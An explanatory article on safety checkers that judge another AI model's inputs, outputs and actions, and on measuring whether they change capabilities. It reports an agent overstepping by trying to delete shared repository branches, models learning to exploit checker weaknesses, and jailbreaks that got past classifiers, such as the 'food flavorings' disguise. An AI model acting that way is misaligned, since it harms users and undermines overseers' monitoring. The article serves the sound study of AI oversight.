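# Safety checks by a second AI model, and how to show that they leave capabilities unchanged

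## What a checking model is, and what "capabilities unchanged" can mean

A checking model, or *checker*, is an AI model that judges what another AI model receives, writes or is about to do. The other model, the *main model*, does the user's task, such as answering a question or writing a program. The checker returns a *verdict*, which may be allow or block, a score, or a written reason, and the surrounding software acts on it. Training a language model to refuse harmful requests is not reliable enough on its own, so AI companies add checkers.

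Because a checker is separate from the main model, its makers often describe it as a safety measure that leaves capabilities unchanged. That phrase can refer to at least four different claims. They range from easy to very hard to prove, and evidence for one is often useless for proving the others.

### Where a check can sit

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's log that began with a request to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work in a code repository).

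A check on the *input* runs before the main model responds. In a chat product, it examines the user's prompt. For an agent, the input also includes whatever the agent fetches, such as files, web pages and command results. Any of these may contain instructions that an attacker has planted (a *prompt injection*). Claude Code has a checker that scans this material and, when a passage looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, adds a warning to the text that the main model receives.

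A check on the *output* inspects what the main model produces, either while it is writing or after it has finished. OpenAI has built a monitoring system in which small detectors run at every token (the word fragment a language model produces at each step) and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. The company aims for an alert within 30 minutes, which is soon enough to contain an agent that works for hours but far too late to stop the model from writing a harmful sentence.

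A check on an *action* happens after the agent decides to act and before the action is carried out. In the branch incident, the agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode sends such a command to a checker before it runs. The checker should block it, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The agent then receives the denial with the reason and can look for a safer route. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the software prompts the human. Anthropic has since turned auto mode on by default for several subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

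Designers also have to choose how much of the conversation the checker sees, and more is not always better. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose from the action checker so that the agent cannot talk the checker into a bad decision. In its chat products, however, a checker that saw only the answer missed attacks in which the main model was told to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that judging each answer together with its question cut successful attacks by more than half, but took 50% more computing power.

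### Kinds of checker

The simplest checker is a *rule filter*, a fixed list with no learning involved. Claude Code uses one to allow file reads and text searches. The filter also allows edits inside the user's project, which the user can review later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a model for checking.

A *trained classifier* is a model trained for a single sorting job. Anthropic wrote rules in ordinary language about what its chat models may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with synthesizing the most tightly controlled chemical-weapons agents. Anthropic then generated artificial examples from the rules and trained classifiers on them.

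A *probe* works on numbers instead of text. While the main model processes a prompt, it computes a long vector of numbers for every token, its internal *activations*, and a probe is a very small classifier that takes those vectors as its input. The simplest kind appears in work at Google DeepMind by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Let $x_j$ be the activation vector of token $j$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens, taken from a layer near the middle of the main model. The probe raises a flag when

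$$\sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j + b\right) > \tau$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are numbers the probe has learned, $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is a threshold set by the developer. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Averaging is a weak point in the formula because one harmful passage in a very long document barely changes the average. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and got better results from designs that use the highest-scoring token or stretch of text.

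A *prompted model* is a general-purpose language model instructed to classify what it receives. It handles unfamiliar material better than a probe does, but a prompted model as strong as the main model could double the cost of every exchange. Developers therefore chain checkers into a *cascade*. In the DeepMind version, the probe alone classifies the clear cases, and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash model classifies only the cases whose probe score falls between two thresholds. The cascade used Flash in fewer than one case in ten and still missed fewer attacks than Flash alone. However, the error bars on the comparison are wide, and the techniques did little against attackers who adapted their prompts to the checker.

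The most elaborate kind is a *reviewing agent*, which can investigate before it gives a verdict. OpenAI has one for code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) compared a reviewer that received only the changed lines with one that could search the whole repository and run the program. The second caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

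### Counting a checker's errors

A checker can block something harmless or let something harmful through. Anthropic's tests of the action checker in auto mode give a worked example. The company ran it on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, which count here as harmless, and on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user asked for. The published rates correspond to roughly these counts:

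| | Checker blocks | Checker allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |
| Harmful actions | 43 | 9 | 52 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the checker blocks, here 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful items that it lets through, here 9 in 52, or 17%. *Recall* is one minus the miss rate, here 83%. *Precision* is the share of blocked items that were harmful, here 43 of 83, or about 52%.

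Precision depends heavily on how common harmful actions are. Anthropic collected the 52 harmful actions separately, so their share in the table can't be used to estimate how common they are in everyday use. If only five actions in 10,000 were harmful, the same checker would correctly block about four actions and wrongly block 40, and its precision would drop to around 9%. The miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases. The checker missed nine of them, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 9% to 30%.

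A stricter threshold usually lowers the miss rate and raises the false positive rate. The fast first stage of the same checker misses only 6.6% of the harmful actions but would block 8.5% of the harmless ones, and a slower second stage exists to clear most of those. The false positive rate, in the top row of the table, is the one that matters for a claim that a check has no downside for users. But it means little without the miss rate, because a checker that allows everything has a false positive rate of zero and protects nobody.

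### Checks compared with changes to the model

Other safety methods work on the main model. In *refusal training*, developers adjust the model's *weights* (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) until it declines harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), compared with 59% for its predecessor. Developers can go further with *removal of knowledge*, by keeping dangerous material out of the training data or training the model until it can no longer reproduce that material.

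*Steering* adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs, which pushes the computation in a chosen direction without changing the weights. A probe also uses activations, but only reads them. Steering can fail even where a probe works. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used probes to detect when a model was about to state something false, then tried to correct the error by steering. The probes worked to a useful degree, but steering failed to correct the errors in all seven models.

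Companies combine these methods in one product. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra lists new refusal training and a monitoring system, which the company runs "with significant compute cost" over all of the model's external work with tools. Comparing scores with the monitor on and off would measure the monitor's effect, but not what the refusal training had already done to the weights.

Researchers call the price of such training the *alignment tax* or *safety tax*. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

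$$T = \max\big(J(\theta_0) - J(\theta),\ 0\big)$$

where $J$ is the model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks, $\theta_0$ its weights before safety training and $\theta$ its weights afterwards. The measured values vary enormously. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained a reasoning model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 safety examples, and its average on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4% to 56.3% with one set of examples and to 32.5% with another. A 7-billion-weight relative fared worse still. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, saw its average fall from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, and won part of the loss back (42.3% to 48.7%) by having the model first rephrase the safety examples in its own words. Sun and colleagues, who adjusted each training step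 so that it would not work against reasoning, report a drop of 0.7 points for one 7-billion-weight model and a small gain for one twice that size. All of these are research recipes on openly available models, and a commercial developer's tax could be quite different. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws the sensible conclusion that one should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that a loss is unavoidable.

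By this definition a checker has no alignment tax, because it leaves $\theta$ equal to $\theta_0$ and the difference is zero without any testing. That is the strongest argument for checkers, but the definition covers only the model. The alignment researcher Jan Leike uses a wider one in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He counts any fall in performance against an unaligned baseline, including cases where content restrictions stop an image generator from serving legitimate users, and suggests expressing the loss as the extra computation needed to make up for it. If a system must always produce two attempts to match the old quality, the tax is 100%. By Leike's definition a checker can have a large tax. Anthropic's first generation of chat classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The next generation reduced the extra computation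 to about 1%, and in a month of real traffic it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

### Four claims in one phrase

*Model capability* is what the main model's weights can do without a checker. *System performance* is how well the main model, the checker and the surrounding software do a task together. The two differed in a June 2026 release, when Anthropic published a single set of weights in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone else. Fable 5 has extra classifiers, and when they flag a request in one of the company's own apps, the software hands it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is called a *fallback*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) uses Mythos 5 to report the model's underlying capabilities and Fable 5 to report what ordinary users get, and the scores are similar except where the classifiers trigger. Similarly, OpenAI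 notes that its published cyber results for Astra come from a special access programme and do not describe the default product.

The word "unchanged" is also ambiguous, because it rules out a rise as well as a fall. A claim of *no loss* addresses customers' fear of a worse product, while a claim of *no gain* addresses critics' fear that a safety project is really a way to build a stronger system. Checkers can cause both losses and gains. A false positive stops work that should have gone ahead, but a reviewer that finds a bug improves the finished program, and programmers change their code after 52.7% of the comments that OpenAI's reviewer leaves. If a system loses 20 tasks to wrong blocks and gains 20 from useful corrections, its average stays the same, but the gains don't help the 20 users whose work it blocked.

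A claim that someone can test has to name five things.

1. The *object*: the weights, the whole system, or AI development outside the product.
2. The *direction*: no loss, no gain, or neither.
3. The *baseline*. For a checker this should be the same main model with the checker inactive, which makes the test an *on/off comparison*. Last year's product is a poor baseline, because many other things will have changed since.
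4. The *set of tasks*. A checker for biology will leave a mathematics test untouched, however much legitimate biology it blocks.
5. The *equivalence margin*: the largest difference in score that will still count as no change, which the tester has to fix before seeing the results.

The figures in *SAVeR²* show what happens when the last two are missing. The paper describes its method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". For the 7-billion-weight model, the average over five tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. That drop is within a margin of one point but outside a margin of half a point, and the paper sets neither. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so a single extra right answer there would raise the average by almost as much as it fell. The score on one of the two coding tests dropped by six points, from 39.8 to 33.7. Little of this drop is visible in the average, because it is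 spread over five tests and small gains on three of the others offset a little under half of it. The average also excludes refusals. The original model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. After safety training it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% in a variant with extra training against this fault.

Filled in, a claim might read: on these 500 permitted coding tasks, the product with its checker active solves at most one percentage point fewer than the same main model with the checker inactive. That is a good deal narrower than "capabilities unchanged", and it could turn out to be false, which is what makes it worth testing. The same discipline separates four claims that people often run together:

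| Claim | Object | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are the same | The main model's file of weights | A match between the file used with the checker and the file used without it |
| Users lose nothing on permitted tasks | System performance, downwards | An on/off comparison on permitted work that counts blocks, fallbacks and delays, with any loss inside the margin |
| The system gains nothing | System performance, upwards | An on/off comparison on tasks where a verdict could help, including retries and the choice among several attempts, with any gain inside the margin |
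| AI development in general is not sped up | The field outside the product | Evidence on who else uses the checker, its data or its methods, and for what |

None of these claims implies another. With Fable 5, the weights are the same, but a user with a legitimate security question may still get an answer from a weaker model. A code reviewer can improve everything the system delivers without changing the main model's weights. A developer could also retrain a model, change every weight and find that its scores had not moved. The fourth claim concerns *capabilities externalities*, side effects by which safety work makes AI systems in general more capable. Researchers disagree about how often these occur, and testing a single product cannot settle the question.

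### The easiest claim to prove, and its price

A developer can prove that the weights are the same by comparing *checksums*, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Changing any number in a file changes its checksum, so the developer only needs to check that the two match, with no benchmark or margin. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the comparison because the leading companies keep their weights secret, so they have to take the developer's word.

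In some cases, though, the claim that the main model was left as it was is false or proves less than it seems to. OpenAI's code reviewer and its code-writing model are the same underlying model in two roles, and the company trained the reviewing skill into it. Trębacz and colleagues describe a checker in the sense that matters for oversight, but they can't argue that the main model was left as it was, because the training that produced the reviewer also changed the writer. Claude Code's input check is a milder case, because it leaves the weights alone but adds a warning to the text the main model receives, and a model that receives different text will behave differently. Matching weights guarantee the same behaviour only when the model also gets the same input and runs under the same settings.

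If a checking model leaves the main model's capabilities unchanged, the main model also keeps any dangerous abilities it had. Anthropic found that attempts to trick its unguarded model into giving harmful help succeeded 86% of the time, and that the first generation of classifiers reduced this to 4.4%. Because the improvement came from the classifiers, it disappears if someone switches them off, or steals the main model's weights and runs them without the classifiers.

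Anthropic accepts this for biology. In section 2.1.2.2 of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It judges that the model falls short of its threshold for novel weapons, but says this judgment is much less clear than it was for earlier models. Anthropic thinks the new biology classifiers reduce the risk, but that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the unguarded abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It does not believe that such states are currently prioritizing an attempt.

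Refusal training does not clearly solve this problem. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) examined how 26 models handle culturally sensitive questions and found that safety training made them refuse more often but did not make their remaining answers less accurate, which suggests that they still had the knowledge. This evidence is indirect, because a model that refuses the questions it would have got wrong will also look accurate on the rest. Of the methods described here, only knowledge removal tries to take the ability out of the weights. A developer who chooses it can no longer use a matching checksum as evidence and has to measure what else the model lost.

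## How the use made of a verdict decides its effect on performance

A checker can raise, lower or not change a system's score, depending on the checker's accuracy and on what the surrounding software does with the verdict. *OnFail Actions*, a manual page from Guardrails AI, which makes software for checking model output, lists seven responses to a failed check. Suppose a filter for toxic language flags the reply "damn you!". The software can send the error message to the main model and ask again, cut the flagged word and deliver "you!", leave out the field that failed, return nothing, stop with an error, or deliver the reply unchanged and log the failure. The seventh option is to cut the word, check again, and ask the model again only if the second check fails.

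Agent toolkits offer similar choices. In OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a check on a tool call can let the call through, skip it and give the agent a message, or halt the run. In a companion library from OpenAI, a single setting determines which of the last two happens, and by default the call is skipped and the agent continues. Two customers with the same main model and checker can therefore get different scores if they configure this setting differently.

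### Blocking and retrying

Suppose each attempt at a permitted task is either correct or wrong. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is correct, $a$ the chance that the checker accepts a correct attempt, and $b$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Both $a$ and $b$ concern correctness, not harm. Because the task is permitted, any block by a safety checker is a false positive, even if the attempt was wrong. Assume for now that attempts are independent, and count an undelivered answer as a failure.

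For example, if $p = 0.5$, $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.6$, then 500 of 1,000 attempts are correct, and the checker accepts 475 of these. It also accepts 300 of the 500 wrong ones. It blocks the remaining 225 attempts, of which 25 are correct.

If a block ends the matter, the system's score is

$$pa = 0.475$$

This can never exceed $p$, because $a$ is at most 1. But 475 of the 775 delivered answers are correct, so a developer who looks only at delivered answers will see accuracy rise from 50% to 61%, even though users receive fewer correct answers than before. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) treats the two quantities separately for this reason. Accuracy on accepted items is 100% even if the checker accepts only one item, as long as that item is correct.

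Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found a loss of this kind on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bugs from real software projects. With one attempt per bug, the agent fixed 32.5% of them. When the system delivered a patch only if a checking model gave it a score of at least 0.5, the figure fell to 25.1%, which implies that the checker accepted only about 77% of the correct patches. Blocking can still do more good than harm. In the earlier example, it removes 200 wrong answers and 25 correct ones, so it is a net benefit if the harm from a wrong answer is more than an eighth of the benefit from a correct one.

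With one retry, the 225 blocked tasks get a second attempt, and 47.5% of those attempts are both correct and accepted. That adds 107 solved tasks and brings the score to about 0.58. With unlimited retries every task ends in an accepted answer, so the score equals the share of correct answers among accepted ones:

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b} = \frac{0.475}{0.775} \approx 0.61$$

This is above $p$ exactly when $a$ exceeds $b$, because retrying until acceptance multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $a/b$. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 1 and end at about 1.58 to 1.

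Iyengar gives one formula for all of these cases. Let $s = pa + (1-p)b$ be the chance that the checker accepts an attempt. With at most $N$ attempts, the score is

$$S_N = \frac{pa}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

$N = 1$ is the block-only case, $N = 2$ allows one retry, and the expression in brackets approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The table applies the formula to five checkers, all with $p = 0.5$.

| Checker | Block only | One retry | Unlimited retries | Average attempts with unlimited retries |
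|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ($a=1$, $b=0$) | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| The example ($a=0.95$, $b=0.6$) | 0.475 | 0.582 | 0.613 | 1.29 |
| Slightly informative ($a=0.6$, $b=0.5$) | 0.300 | 0.435 | 0.545 | 1.82 |
| Blind to correctness ($a=b=0.6$) | 0.300 | 0.420 | 0.500 | 1.67 |
| Misleading ($a=0.6$, $b=0.95$) | 0.300 | 0.368 | 0.387 | 1.29 |

The slightly informative checker has $a$ above $b$, but with one retry the system performs worse with it than with no checker. It needs three retries before the score passes 0.5. A developer therefore cannot tell whether a checker will help just from knowing that it is "better than chance", because a strict limit on retries can turn a gain into a loss.

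### A safety check that knows nothing about correctness

When $a = b$, the formula for unlimited retries reduces to $p$. Accepted attempts are then a random sample of all attempts, so retrying uses computation without raising the score above $p$. Many safety checkers probably come close to $a = b$ on permitted work. For example, there is no particular reason for a chemical weapons classifier to accept right answers to a homework problem more often than wrong ones. Such checkers also block far less than the one in the table. At $a = b = 0.996$, blocking alone lowers a score of 0.5 to 0.498, and one retry recovers nearly all of the difference.

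For a system that only blocks, retries or falls back, the effect on performance also has a limit that can be found without estimating $a$ or $b$. Leaving delay aside, results can differ only on tasks where the checker intervened, so neither the loss nor the gain can exceed the share of such tasks. This must be a share of tasks, not of single actions. Anthropic's action checker blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, but if blocks were independent, an agent that takes 100 actions per task would be blocked at least once in about a third of its tasks. The limit would then be 33 percentage points, which is too loose to support any claim.

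A safety checker can also be misleading in the sense of the last row. On a legitimate security task, a working exploit looks more alarming than one that does nothing, so a cyber classifier may block correct attempts more often than wrong ones. If the system retries after each block, it continues until an attempt looks harmless enough to pass, and that attempt often won't work.

### When attempts are not independent

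Real attempts are rarely independent, mainly because some tasks are harder than others. Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems succeed 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one for 96% of problems. Based on the measured solve rates, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

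Differences in $p$ between tasks can also remove the gain in the example. Suppose $p = 0.5$ is an average over tasks that the main model always solves and an equal number that it never solves. Unlimited retries then bring the score to 0.5 instead of 0.61, because they recover correct answers that the checker wrongly blocked but don't help with tasks the model never solves. Applying the formula to each task with its own $p$, $a$ and $b$, then averaging the results, accounts for these differences.

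Differences in difficulty also explain why more retries can do harm. A task that has already used up many attempts is probably a hard one, and on a hard task an acceptance is more likely to be a mistake. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives that, among tasks that pass the check only once the number of attempts reaches $N$, the expected share of false acceptances rises with $N$. If attempts were independent, the expected value of each would be $pa - c(1-p)b$, where $c$ is the harm of a delivered wrong answer relative to the value of a correct one. This value would be the same for the first attempt and the hundredth, so one should either retry for ever or not start. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, however, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, and that it fell to zero for some weak models when wrong programs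 were heavily penalised. They drew 200 attempts per problem on a set of short programming tasks, accepted the first that passed a basic set of tests, and judged it with a more thorough set.

The checker also repeats its mistakes. In *VerifierBench* (2026), language models wrote programs to check agents' work. Between 88% and 96% of the wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every attempt at a task, right or wrong, so retries could not help. If the 5% of wrong rejections in the example came from 5% of tasks on which the checker rejects everything, unlimited retries would reach 0.58 instead of 0.61. This pattern seems likely for safety checkers, since a classifier that rejects an answer because of the question's subject will probably reject every other answer too.

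Asking more checkers does not reliably help. On MATH-500, another set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judging models. When Iyengar replaced one judge's verdict with a majority of nine calls, acceptance of correct answers rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, but acceptance of wrong answers rose from 50.7% to 53.4%, a proportionally larger increase. The final score hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the final score by up to 4.8 points.

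The value of $b$ also depends on the main model, because stronger models make subtler mistakes. On the short programming tasks, the basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. Anyone who replaces the main model therefore has to measure $a$ and $b$ again.

### Fallback and choosing among attempts

Fallback gives a weighted average of two scores. In the simplest arrangement the checker reads the request, and the software hands a share $f$ of permitted requests to a second model before the main model answers:

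$$(1-f)\,p + f\,q$$

Here $p$ is the main model's score on the requests it keeps and $q$ is the second model's score on the flagged ones. If the main model would have scored 0.5 on every kind of request, the checker flags 1% of requests, and the second model scores 0.3 on those, the system scores 0.498 overall. But for people whose requests the checker flags, the score drops from 0.5 to 0.3. The published scores of Claude Fable 5 are a real example.

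The result changes if the checker judges the finished answer. In the example, the second model then takes over the 225 blocked tasks, and the total is $0.475 + 0.225 \times 0.3$, or about 0.54. The weaker model raises the score because its 30% solve rate is higher than the 11% of blocked attempts that were correct. This estimate is probably too high, because models tend to fail on the same problems (the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, a model from another company, correlate at 0.80), so the second model will do worse on blocked tasks than on average.

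In best-of-n selection the main model makes $n$ attempts and a checker picks one. With a perfect checker the system fails only if all $n$ attempts are wrong, which gives

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

or 0.94 for four attempts at $p = 0.5$. A perfect checker is rare outside fields like formal proof. If the checker from the example picks at random among the attempts it accepts, the formula for $S_N$ applies again with $N = n$, because a random accepted attempt is as good as the first accepted one. Four attempts then give 0.61. Retrying with a limit of four gives the same score for an average of 1.29 attempts, so selection of this kind is mostly a waste of computing power.

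If a checker returns a score, a better rule is to deliver the attempt with the highest score. With a single attempt, this rule changes nothing because the system always delivers that attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, it beat the best of three fixed thresholds by 1.8 points at one attempt and by 4.4 points at sixteen. However, the quality of the top-scored attempt depends on the task. Selection by Weaver, a score that combines many weak checkers, reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, it reached about 43%, less than a single call to one judge achieved.

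### Sending back a written reason

The retries so far started from nothing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a retry with the same prompt, evidence and workspace has learned nothing about the failure. A written reason can change that, and so can a misleading one. If $p'$ is the chance that an attempt made with the reason in hand is correct, one retry gives

$$pa + (1-s)\,p'a$$

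With $p' = 0.7$, the example scores 0.62, which is higher than its score with unlimited retries and no reason given. If a mistaken reason lowered $p'$ to 0.1, the score would be 0.496, slightly lower than with no checker.

*Seq@K* (2026) compared several kinds of feedback on tasks graded against a list of criteria. It gave 30 tasks to each of three main models and measured the share of initially failed criteria that the model's best attempt satisfied. Fresh attempts without feedback satisfied 31% to 39% of them. Attempts made after the model was told only whether it had passed or failed did no better (2.1 points worse, with an interval from 11.5 worse to 5.8 better). Feedback from a critic that was given the criteria raised the share to between 70% and 77%. Comments from a critic without the criteria helped two of the models but seemed to hurt the third, Claude Opus 4.7, which satisfied 26%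 with the comments and 37% without. The large gain from the critic with the criteria should not count as the ordinary effect of giving a reason, because that critic can pass the answers along. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against the coding version of this mistake, in which the retry receives a hidden test that the finished product would never have.

A reason's effect on performance depends on whether it gives the main model information it can use. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested two open models on 50 text adventure games with at most four calls each. Feedback that gave the error's location, the value there and the permitted alternatives raised the success rate by 44 and 42 points over raw error messages. Feedback with only the location and value had a success rate close to that of raw messages, so most of the gain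 came from the list of alternatives. A safety checker that writes "delete only the local branches" also supplies an alternative, even if its makers didn't intend it to.

Feedback can also improve performance even when it has little to do with the specific failure. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) studied models that write programs for robots. After a failure, the model received an instruction from a fixed table, such as "MUST grasp the object before lifting". With these instructions, the models recovered from 85.3% of 252 failures within five retries, compared with 68.3% without them. Instructions taken from a different episode worked about equally well, as did one fixed instruction per task. The developer could presumably have gotten much of the benefit without a checker by putting such advice in the first prompt. Incorrect feedback can also do harm. *Imperfect Visual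 Verification for Code Edition* (2026) examined 138 rounds of feedback on programs that draw diagrams. Some of the feedback was wrong because the checker had described things that were not in the picture, and the main models sometimes ignored or misread correct feedback.

### The verdict as a training reward

A developer can also train the main model on the verdicts, rewarding accepted attempts and penalizing blocked ones. This changes the weights, so the first claim, that the weights are the same, no longer holds. Training on a safety checker's blocks amounts to refusal training, and it can reduce capabilities in the same way, a loss known as the safety tax.

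Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a common training method that draws a group of attempts and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If $w$ is the share of attempts that are wrong, their simplest model gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{a-b}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of $a - b$ decides everything. Wrong attempts become rarer if $a$ exceeds $b$, stay as common as they were if the two are equal, and take over if $b$ is larger. The researchers saw the same boundary when they trained a small Qwen model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards.

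The same boundary applies to unlimited retries, but it matters more in training. A retry loop multiplies the odds by $a/b$ once and stops at 0.61 in the example. Training pushes in the same direction at every step, so in the model even a poor checker eventually brings $w$ to zero, and a better one only does so faster. A developer who knows $a$ and $b$ can correct for the checker's errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) replaces each verdict $v$ (1 for accept, 0 for block) with $(v-b)/(a-b)$, which averages 1 for correct attempts and 0 for wrong ones. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.1$, this came close to training on error-free rewards. The correction cannot work for a blind checker, because $a - b$ is then zero.

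The optimistic half of the theory depends on constant error rates. A checker that always accepts one kind of wrong answer will keep rewarding it, and $b$ will rise as the main model produces more such answers. Stroebl and colleagues raise this as a safety concern, because the trained model may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses instead of solving the task.

### Delay, cost and time limits

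A checker can lower an agent's score without blocking any actions, because each check takes time. Suppose an agent has 60 minutes for a task and takes 300 actions, and each check adds two seconds. The checks take ten minutes in total, so any run that needed more than 50 minutes without them now fails. If 4% of previously successful runs took that long, the score falls from 50% to 48%. You could not detect this drop by counting false positives.

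Developers can hide some of the delay by running the check alongside the main model. OpenAI's toolkit does this by default when checking the user's input, but the main model may already have spent tokens or used tools when the verdict arrives. The toolkit can also wait for the verdict before starting the main model, which OpenAI recommends when starting it sooner is too costly or risky. A slow checker can also fail without anyone noticing. In Claude Code, users can attach their own checks to tool calls, and Anthropic's documentation says that most such checks do not block the call if they run out of time, unless the user has set them to. A check that times out without blocking the call leaves the score unchanged but provides no protection.

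We have little direct evidence of how much delay lowers performance in practice. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) varied the computing resources available to the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and found that scores differed by six percentage points between the tightest and most generous settings. Anthropic also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly at busy hours, but did not measure this. The experiment mainly varied memory and processors, so it shows that the computing environment can change a score by several points, but it did not test whether checkers do. Time limits are now less of a problem on that benchmark, because Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task and the strongest models rarely or never run out of time. Results from such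 a generous test are weak evidence of how delay would affect a product with a tight deadline.

The cost of checking matters even where time does not, because the money could have paid for more attempts. In Iyengar's comparison, a judge's verdict cost as much as an attempt. Spending the budget on nine verdicts per attempt gave scores 3.8 points below the best use of the same budget on GPQA and 1.7 points below it on MATH-500. Using one verdict and spending the rest on attempts lost 2.6 points on GPQA and almost nothing on MATH-500. A comparison of performance with and without a checker should therefore state whether both sides had the same number of attempts or the same budget, since a checker can pass when attempts are equal and fail when budgets are equal, or the reverse.

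### Reading a system diagram

Someone who has only a diagram of a system can't calculate its score but can rule out some claims about it.

1. Mark every arrow that leaves the checker, including those to logs, dashboards and human reviewers. Add the cases that diagrams usually leave out: what happens when the checker crashes or runs out of time.
2. Follow each arrow until it reaches the user, a second model, the main model's input or a store of training data. If it returns to the main model, find the limit on retries and find out whether any text travels with the verdict.
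3. Note where the answer has to wait for the checker. Wherever it does, a claim of no loss needs a test under the product's real time limits.
4. Look up each arrow in the table. A claim about the whole system holds only if it survives every row that applies.

| Where the verdict goes | Weights the same | Users lose nothing | The system gains nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A log, after the answer has gone out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
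| A block that ends the task | Yes | Only within a margin; the loss is at most the share of permitted tasks blocked | Yes |
| Fallback before the main model answers | Yes | Only within a margin, unless the second model is as good on flagged requests | Yes, if the second model is no better on flagged requests |
| Fallback after a blocked answer | Yes | Needs a test | Needs a test |
| A retry with a bare verdict | Yes | Needs a test; depends on $a$, $b$ and the retry limit | Yes, if $a$ is no greater than $b$ on every task |
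| A written reason to the main model | Yes | Needs a test | Needs a test; a gain is likely if the reason names alternatives |
| A choice among several attempts | Yes | Needs a test | No, unless the checker is blind to correctness |
| A training reward or a filter on training data | No | Needs a test against the old weights | Needs a test against the old weights |

Suppose a checker sits between an agent and its command line, and its denials go both to the agent and to a log. Returning a denial to the agent doesn't change the model's weights, but it could lower or raise the agent's performance, so only measurement can show that performance is unchanged. The log's effect depends on who uses it. If the team that trains the next version does, the claim that the checker leaves the weights alone holds only until that version is released.

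## Comparing one model with its checks on and off

A system diagram shows where a checker could change a model's score. To measure whether it does, the tester runs the model with the checker on and with it off, using the same weights, tasks, settings and number of attempts. The tester also has to log every time the checker flags something, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a difference in score comes from the checker or from something else.

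Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are a rare public example, because they have the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic published scores for both in June 2026, and for their successors, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, in September.

### What has to match

Settings can change a score as much as a checker does. Anthropic ran GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and got 83%. Harbor, which maintains the benchmark's leaderboard, got 81% with the same agent software and reasoning effort. Neither run tested a checker, but the gap between them is larger than most published differences between Mythos and Fable.

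Unequal numbers of attempts do less harm, at least when comparing averages. In September, Anthropic compared an average over 10 attempts per task for Mythos 5.1 with an average over 15 for Fable 5.1. This is acceptable, although the averages differ in precision. Comparing how many tasks each solved at least once would be unfair, because Fable 5.1 had five more attempts at each task.

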